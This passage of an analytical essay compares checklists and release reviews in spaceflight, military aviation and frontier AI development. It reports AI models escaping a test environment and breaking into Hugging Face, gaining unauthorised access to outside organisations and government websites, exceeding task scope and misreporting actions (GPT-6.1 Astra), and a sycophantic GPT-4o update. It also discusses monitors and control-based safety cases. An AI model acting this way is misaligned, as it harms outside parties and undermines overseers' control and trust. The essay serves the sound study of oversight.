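Normally a contractor had to convince NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that this time the roles had switched, and his team had tried to show that the boosters would not work but "couldn't prove absolutely" that they wouldn't.

Neither side had enough evidence to prove its case. The coldest previous launch had left the most soot behind the primary seal, but soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who kept objecting, could not quantify the danger. When data are this inconclusive, the decision depends largely on which side has the burden of proof, and under the usual rule the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

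Mulloy's defence was that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. His objection to the timing was reasonable, because a limit first proposed the night before a launch will look like an excuse for delay, and everyone will judge it knowing the consequences of postponing. But his argument also relied on the earlier flights having been safe, and none of them had exposed the seals to such cold.

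Moore could have stopped the launch but did not know about the engineers' objections, and the engineers had no power to stop it themselves. Thiokol's executives knew about the objections and, given what Hardy had said, could almost certainly have stopped the launch by repeating their first recommendation. The Commission concluded that they reversed it at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

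Managers were also under pressure to meet NASA's target of 24 flights a year, which the House Committee on Science and Technology found had contributed to unsafe launches.

### Columbia: a problem under another name

When the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and struck a wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed such debris, but foam had come off on most flights.

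If managers classed an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", the rules required someone to fix the problem or prove that it did not threaten safety before the next launch. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle, and NASA's photographic analysts recommended classing this as an anomaly. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers instead assigned an "action", a task to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. Because the strike was not classed as an anomaly, shuttles could fly again before anyone had fixed the problem or shown that it did not threaten safety.

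Managers discussed the foam at the review for the next flight, where they saw slides claiming that it was safe to fly, partly because the design had not changed and experienced people had applied the foam. But the design had changed, and foam applied by experienced people had come off before.

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. Its calculation left out several known cases, as well as flights without usable photographs. The Board estimated that the area shed foam on about 10% of flights. Over two flights, the chance of at least one foam loss is about 2% using the safety office's figure and 19% using the Board's.

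The head of safety questioned the reasoning, and the participants agreed to describe foam loss as an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". NASA defined an accepted risk as one that was fully understood and unlikely to happen again, and foam loss was neither. The managers signed the certificate. The review papers for Columbia's flight did not cover the earlier foam loss, and the rules did not require them to, because it was classed only as an action.

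Here too, according to *Today*, investigators could not find anyone who had asked for proof that the panels on the wing's edge could survive a typical foam strike. The programme also had a deadline, because a long delay would have kept a crew on the International Space Station beyond its 180-day limit and postponed an important new section of the station.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains how she applied the idea to both accidents. It fits them well, but Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Board's report that compares them, so the report is not independent support for her theory.

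### The safety case and the Nimrod

Both shuttle reviews accepted past flights as evidence of safety. A safety case is meant to prevent this by making someone write out the whole argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An aircraft's safety case might include the claim that leaking fuel will not catch fire because it cannot reach anything hot, supported by an inspection of the pipes. A reviewer can then check the inspection or look for a hot surface missing from the argument.

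Unlike Google's checklist, a safety case doesn't depend on someone having written the right questions after an earlier disaster. This makes it attractive for new technology, and AI developers have recently taken an interest in it. The drawback is that the people who write a safety case choose which dangers to examine, and they usually want to conclude that the system is safe.

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation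 of deviance*.

Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and said it had missed the key dangers. He found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The defence company QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which had made writing the safety case a "tickbox" exercise (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

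The safety case was supposed to put the burden of proof on people who said the aircraft was safe, but they took that conclusion for granted and produced documents to support it. This is the same fidelity problem as in the operating room where staff recorded far more checks than they made.

Defenders of safety cases blame the way people used them. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, points out that the armed forces had introduced them only in 2002 and that other industries had struggled with them too. It concludes that safety cases are worthless unless safety is part of everyday engineering and operations. Haddon-Cave also wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed making them shorter, having the people who run the system write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the name would not presuppose that the system was safe.

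The government rejected only four of the 84 recommendations, including the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The UK Ministry of Defence still uses safety cases, as its *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) shows.

The defence is plausible, since nobody can learn much about a method from people who didn't really apply it. But if every failure counts as misuse, the defence is hard to test. A ministry could learn more by planting a few known hazards in mock safety cases and recording how many its reviewers catch. If careful reviewers missed most of them, the method would be at fault, and not just the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case.

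### The launches that nobody investigates

The three investigations are unusually good case reports because investigators could question witnesses and obtain documents to establish who knew what and when. They show convincingly that an organisation can complete every step of a review and still miss a serious doubt that some of its own staff hold. They don't establish how often this happens, because nobody examined the safe flights in the same detail. NASA launched six times with the O-ring constraint waived before it lost Challenger, and an investigator looking at any one of those launches alone might have concluded that the waiver was sensible.

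Successful reviews are even harder to study. On 27 January 1986, the day before the accident, NASA's managers called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds. No commission investigated whether that decision was wise or overcautious. If Thiokol had stood by its first recommendation not to launch that evening, the shuttle would probably have flown on a warmer day and landed safely. The engineers would have had no accident to point to, and some managers would have remembered them mainly for an expensive delay.

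An organisation can recover some of this evidence if it records every release it delays and tests whether the doubt was justified. NASA could have chilled a full-sized booster joint to the forecast temperature and pressurised it. A software company can run the version it held back on a copy of its system. Over several years, the results would show what share of the delays had prevented a failure.

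## How frontier AI developers decide whether to release a model

The developer of a frontier AI model often finds out what the model can do only by testing it, and must then judge whether the tests missed anything. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which risks they test for and what must be in place before release. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. These developers typically test their models during training, before release and afterwards.

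These frameworks are content checklists. Their questions are about what a model can do and what would stop it from causing harm, and rarely about whether the people who built it have become too attached to it.

### The questions OpenAI asks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are badly injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be impossible without frontier AI and either immediate or irreversible. Three capabilities currently qualify, and each has two thresholds:

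| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
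| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, adds detail on the testing. Together, the two documents describe roughly this procedure:

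1. **Staff run automated tests** with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold.
2. **They look for further evidence**, for example by asking experts to try to provoke dangerous behaviour or by commissioning outside evaluations.
3. **OpenAI decides whether the model has reached the threshold**, using all the evidence. If it can't rule this out, it may treat the model as having done so.
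4. **Staff put safeguards in place.** A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.
5. **The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards.** This is a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments. OpenAI says it can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection.
6. **OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation**, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

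Step 3 puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as NASA normally did. It also reflects the fact that a poor test score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI treats results from a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The Safety Advisory Group does much of the job that Kahneman and colleagues give to the checklist's administrator, but it can't refuse a proposal as Lisa could. Its members also work for the company that wants to release the model.

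The governance framework includes smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also adds two types of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and under what foreseeable conditions the risk might become unacceptable. It is useful for any pre-decision checklist to ask for these conditions, because they give a later reviewer something specific to watch for. But OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable, and it calls its tiers for loss of control largely "exploratory".

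### Who decides at OpenAI

In the 2025 framework, the "leadership" that makes the final decision is the chief executive or someone he designates. When OpenAI published the governance framework in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but two events that summer led the company to reconsider.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet decided whether to release them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Britain's gateway reviews also depend on an early judgement of risk.

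The other event was an evaluation of a new model, Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as signs of growing risk. On the same day in August, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

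The 2025 rules require OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI took a narrower step, pausing only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model met the threshold. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

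This may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had added safeguards and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model first. But the rule is less strict than it sounds, because the company that wants to resume work also writes the standard it must meet to do so.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive still has the final say. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to outsiders. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. "May" could mean that some decisions never reach the group, or it could just be loose drafting. Until OpenAI says otherwise, it seems safest to assume that the chief executive can still overrule the group.

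The new stages probably matter more than the change in wording. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Norway also holds its first review of public projects early, while the choice is still open.

There is also a dispute about who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. If OpenAI did move its evaluators into the groups whose models they evaluate, the evaluators would be closer to the team making the recommendation. This would resemble the Pentagon's transfer of most oversight of weapons programmes to the services that run them.

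### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, staff prepared one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then shared the final decision on whether the safeguards were sufficient. Giving one executive specific responsibility for safety makes it less likely that everyone will assume someone else has checked, but an officer who reports to the chief executive may be reluctant to oppose him.

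Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a safety case for any model that reached one of the framework's danger levels. The company could make the model generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found it unclear which body, if any, could stop a release without the agreement of Google DeepMind's executives. Since February 2025, the company has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use.

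Meta said in its 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical, and would not release one whose risk it judged high until it had reduced the risk. Microsoft's framework mentions an executive with responsibilities similar to a risk officer's but gives few details.

The developers have also made some of their promises conditional on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a dangerous threshold. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change made in version 3 of its policy.

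A serious argument for these conditions is that if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, it loses customers and influence, and the dangerous capability reaches the public anyway. But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose each is willing to release a model that raises the risk of a disaster by no more than 10% compared with the models already available. Ten releases that each add the full 10% could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), even though every developer followed the rule. A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent this, but developers would have to estimate that risk and stop even when a rival doesn't.

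### Grades for the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

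| Part of the framework | Median | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The second column is meant to show that higher scores are feasible. It probably overstates them a little, because the highest of twelve scores partly reflects luck in the grading. If twelve companies were equally good and the graders' errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score on a criterion would be about 16 points too high on average. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so others can at least check them.

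Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, which is the usual weakness of a content checklist. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many reserved the right to act "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

It is debatable whether a new industry should adopt the practices of an old one. An airline can base its limits on decades of accidents, but nobody can yet say how often a frontier model will help someone make a weapon. Appointing an auditor and writing down who decides, however, require no new science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that the underlying science lacks a stable consensus, but finds that AI developers' safety practices are often at odds with established risk management.

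The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, covers much more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades, with 4.0 equivalent to an A and 0 to an F:

| Company | Average | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B |
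| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The large gaps between companies' grades are probably meaningful, but the small ones may be noise. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. If their grades for one company had a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of seven grades would have a standard error of about 0.26, nearly as large as the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, but a company could reasonably decline to sign it and still make careful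 release decisions.

Both gradings assess documents, disclosures and test results, not whether a company made the right decisions about its models. The index collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and put OpenAI first for risk assessment. The Hugging Face breach happened the following month. Anthropic, which came first overall, disclosed in July that its own model had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. The leading companies may have more capable models and be more willing to admit to incidents, so this does not show that the grades were wrong. But a customer would have been wrong to take a good grade as a sign that the company had its models under control.

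### The GPT-4o update: a doubt without a number

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and started withdrawing the update three days later. It had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained its decision to release a model update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before release, staff checked whether the model did well on standard tests, whether it was safe in areas such as dangerous advice, and whether a small group of users preferred it. The results were encouraging. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

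Like the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, OpenAI's testers had a doubt they couldn't quantify. OpenAI's numbers were also biased, because users tend to like a model that agrees with them, and a test of user preferences could reward the fault the testers had noticed. Testing more users would not have removed this bias and would have made OpenAI more confident of the wrong answer.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if the measurements looked good. Both changes are sensible. Like an item on Google's launch checklist, the new test should catch sycophancy if it recurs. Giving weight to testers' impressions might catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure, but it will also delay some harmless models.

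The case fell outside the three capabilities in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier. A flattering chatbot was unlikely to kill thousands of people at once, but it could still harm many vulnerable users. If a committee considers only catastrophic risks, other harms need a separate review.

### The test in India: a board that nobody asked

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to prevent a wider release.

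Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that the test had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The main claim is therefore fairly well supported, but there is less evidence for his account of what the board did next.

The board asked no questions before the test, and nobody had to overrule an objection. Microsoft may have considered the test too small to count as a release, but for users it was one, because people outside the team were using the model. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by defining a release as any use by outsiders, however few, and by setting access controls so that engineers can't open a model to the public without a recorded approval.

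Oversight above the board did not work well either. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), one of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee rather than from the chief executive. Challenger's launch director also lacked information that people below him had. A company with thousands of staff can't rely on an employee happening to stop a director in a corridor.

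### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released earlier that month. The company had asked whether Astra stayed within the scope and permissions of its task, and whether it accurately told users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either.

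According to Jain, a model that stops whenever it meets an obstacle is safe but lazy, while a persistent one may find a way round a restriction that the user wanted it to respect. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which may explain both why it looked attractive as a product and why it was more likely to exceed its instructions.

OpenAI has not said who objected or who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive stopped the release. It also has not published the bar or the model's score. The decision came just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites, and the day before the leaders of the big AI companies were due to meet the president. A release that went wrong that week would have been unusually embarrassing, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in a quieter month.

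OpenAI's refusal to release the model was still real and costly. In November the company cited the model as an example of one it was holding back until the model could meet its standards. The deciding factor was apparently a standard for everyday behaviour that OpenAI had tightened since the summer. The refusal was not based on a score on one of the three tracked capabilities, and apparently not on the 2025 framework's requirement for safeguards against misaligned models, which applies in some circumstances.

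### What the law requires

None of the main jurisdictions requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. The law mostly requires developers to have a procedure, follow it and tell others about it.

The European Union has the most extensive requirements. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model carries such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

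A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the developer must not go ahead if they aren't. OpenAI's governance framework says the company will update its report after release if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large change in the model's abilities. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, but may skip this if it plans to release a better model within a month.

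Use of the checklist is only partly compulsory, because the developer has to answer the questions but also judges its own answers. The AI Office can challenge those answers later, but millions of people may already be using the model by then.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

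Holding companies to their own promises lets the rules develop with the technology, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A firm can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" pausing at a certain test score, as it could if it had said it "will" pause. The fine is also small. In the previous section's example, a month's delay costs $10 million, ten times the maximum fine for a single violation.

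New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The courts may soon clarify what a state can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth before safety. A trial could force OpenAI to disclose who knew what before a decision, as the shuttle investigations forced NASA to do.

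The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI has cited it as a reason for letting outsiders examine its safety controls.

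### Safety cases for AI models

Safety cases for AI models, as Stelling and colleagues describe them, typically rely on three types of argument:

- **Inability.** The model can't do the dangerous thing, even if someone wants it to.
- **Control.** The model may be able to do it, but safeguards would prevent the harm.
- **Alignment.** The model could do it but is unlikely to try.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities is the easiest to test. It has also been the most convenient for developers, because a model that can't help with a cyberattack needs few safeguards against one. But the argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and OpenAI says its tests give a lower limit. The argument is also weakest for the most capable models. OpenAI could not have used it for Astra's cyber abilities, so it had to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

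Developers have begun to use documents of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or escape its control. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed it and broadly agreed with the conclusion, but disputed parts of the argument. A review like this is much more useful than that of the Nimrod's adviser, who approved the work without reading it.

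In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should need structured safety documents, known as safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced such documents. They may be useful even if they fall short of full safety cases, but they may not offer the same assurance as a safety case for a nuclear plant.

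Outsiders are now testing parts of the argument. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
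2. Strong tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's employees were using it.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose the monitors find no attempts in n sessions, and would catch any given attempt with probability d. The true rate of attempts could still be as high as about

3/(nd)

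at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100,000 sessions without an alarm, the limit is 3 attempts per 100,000 if the monitors catch everything, but 30 per 100,000 if they catch one attempt in ten. A long record of quiet operation is therefore only as reassuring as the monitors are good.

The terms give Apollo some independence, but with significant limits. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In the same article, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

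The outside reports may also give some indication of how well OpenAI's own review works, which its published figures do not. Constantin reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, but this doesn't measure how effective it is. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to bypass its safeguards significantly better than its predecessor, but better training could have achieved this without any review. OpenAI also says that its new requirements slow down releases and give it greater confidence, but that confidence doesn't show that the review works, because the GPT-4o testers' managers were also confident.

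It is unclear whether any developer has published a measurement of the effect of its release review. A useful measurement would include how often reviewers asked for changes, how often executives overruled them, and what happened to the models afterwards.

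## Which findings apply to AI release committees

With so little published by AI developers themselves, most of the evidence has to come from other kinds of decision. These are the main studies described so far:

| Study | Setting | Administrator | Compulsory? | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asare and Wright | Auditors judging a fraud case | The auditors themselves | Within the experiment | Rating of fraud risk | Lower with a checklist, though there was a fraud |
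| Sibbald and colleagues | Doctors reading heart traces | The doctors themselves | Within the experiment | Errors | No significant change |
| Sackett and colleagues | Job interviews | The interviewer | Varied by employer | Correlation of ratings with job performance | 0.42 structured, 0.19 unstructured |
| Miller and colleagues | Investors in young companies | The investors themselves | No approval depended on it | Rating gap between all-male teams and others | Narrowed |
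| Paravisini and Schoar | Loan committees with a credit score | None | The bank gave scores at random | Output and profit | Both rose |
| Jackson and Schneider | Car inspections | The mechanics, with monitoring | Monitored | Revenue | Rose about 20% |
| Friebel and colleagues | Bakeries that dropped two lists | Shop staff | Until removal | Sales | Rose 2.7% |
| Lovallo and Sibony | Survey of large investments | None | Unknown | Managers' reports of process and returns | Returns 6.9 points higher with better process |
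| Haynes and colleagues | Surgery in eight hospitals | A team member | Researchers introduced it | Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Surgery in Ontario | A team member | Hospitals had to report use | Deaths | 0.71% to 0.65%, possibly chance |
| Haugen and colleagues | Surgery in two Norwegian hospitals | A team member | Researchers introduced it in random order | Complications | Fell from 19.9% to 11.5% |
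| NTNU | Norwegian public projects | Outside consultants | Yes | Projects over the larger budget | About 20%, against 15% expected |
| GAO | American weapons programmes | Defence officials | Partly, with waivers | Change in unit cost | −13.1% with an early design review, +33.6% without |
| DORA | Software changes | Outside approvers | Usually | Speed and share of failed changes | Slower, with no fewer failures |
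| Shuttle and Nimrod inquiries | Two launches and an aircraft | Managers and an adviser | Yes | Who knew what | Complete paperwork, missed dangers |

No study in the table combines an independent administrator, compulsory use and a randomised comparison. The most reliable outcome data come from work that people repeat many times, such as surgery and car repairs. The public projects, weapons programmes and shuttle launches are more like a model release, but nobody has a good comparison group for them.

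So a release committee can't expect benefits similar to those in the table, such as the garage's 20%. It is more useful to ask whether the cause of each result is also present at an AI developer.

### What release committees share with other reviewers

The finding that people don't always complete checklists faithfully perhaps carries over best, because it depends on people's incentives rather than on the technology. The mechanics neglected a valuable checklist when nobody monitored them, and the operating-room staff recorded nearly twice as many checks as they made, even though they had nothing to gain from an error. The team that built a model usually wants to release it, so it will probably be no more careful. A committee could guard against this by comparing a sample of the team's answers with the original test logs.

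Release committees also work to deadlines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. The evidence that deadlines distort reviews is weaker than the evidence on fidelity, since it comes mainly from two shuttle accidents. But the Challenger engineers proposed their temperature limit too late, and a committee can easily apply that lesson by agreeing before testing starts which results would stop a release.

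Most of what a committee knows about a model comes from the people recommending it, much as NASA's senior managers relied on papers that left out the O-rings. Unlike those managers, committee members can try the model themselves. They can also speak to the testers directly, which might have helped with the GPT-4o update.

### Where release committees differ

A busy hospital performs more operations in a day than most developers release models in a year. A release committee makes so few decisions that it gets little feedback and can't easily find out which of its questions predict problems. But a committee that meets 20 times a year may be less likely to go through its checklist without thinking than a nurse who reads out the same 19 items several times a day.

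The hazards of AI also change quickly. Surgeons have worried about allergies and sponges left inside patients for decades, but a new AI model may have a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

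A list of possible diagnoses helped doctors only when it included the right one. The surgical results therefore probably overstate how much a fixed content checklist would help a release committee, because new hazards may be missing from it. A bias checklist should stay useful for longer, since people will presumably keep getting too attached to their own proposals, but the experimental evidence that bias checklists work at all is weaker. The best compromise may be a content checklist that the administrator revises after every serious incident at any developer, combined with a premortem to look for hazards not yet on the list.

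Much of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company, so studies that measure a company's revenue or profit provide only partial evidence about release decisions. Some venture funds let one enthusiast approve an investment, but the risk to outsiders is a reason not to allow this for the release of a dangerous model.

A rule that lets any one member block a release can stop many safe models. If each of nine members wrongly objected to 5% of safe models, and their mistakes were independent, the committee would block 37% of safe models (1 − 0.95⁹). It may be better to let any member demand a specific test that would settle the doubt, and to hold the release until someone has run it.

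Experts also disagree about what the tests of AI models show, whereas a nurse who asks about allergies gets an answer with a definite meaning. Brundage and colleagues note that test questions can leak into a model's training data, that it is often unclear whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to, and that the results of adversarial testing depend on the testers' skill.

Suppose a committee initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that safe models always pass the test. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance to about 0.6%. If the test catches only 60%, a pass reduces the chance to about 4%. The checklist would show the same "yes" in both cases, which risks false assurance, as with the Dutch auditors and their disclosure checklist. Teams should have to state how likely each test was to catch the problem.

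The last difference depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can offer it to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary, as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. DORA's argument for lighter and faster checks then has some force, at least for small updates. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies. This kind of release is closer to a shuttle launch, so the findings about burden of proof apply more strongly.

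Even the release of a hosted model is only partly reversible. Withdrawing the model does not undo a cyberattack already carried out with it, and staging the release does not prevent harm that a model causes before release, as in the Hugging Face breach.

### Checklists in AI development

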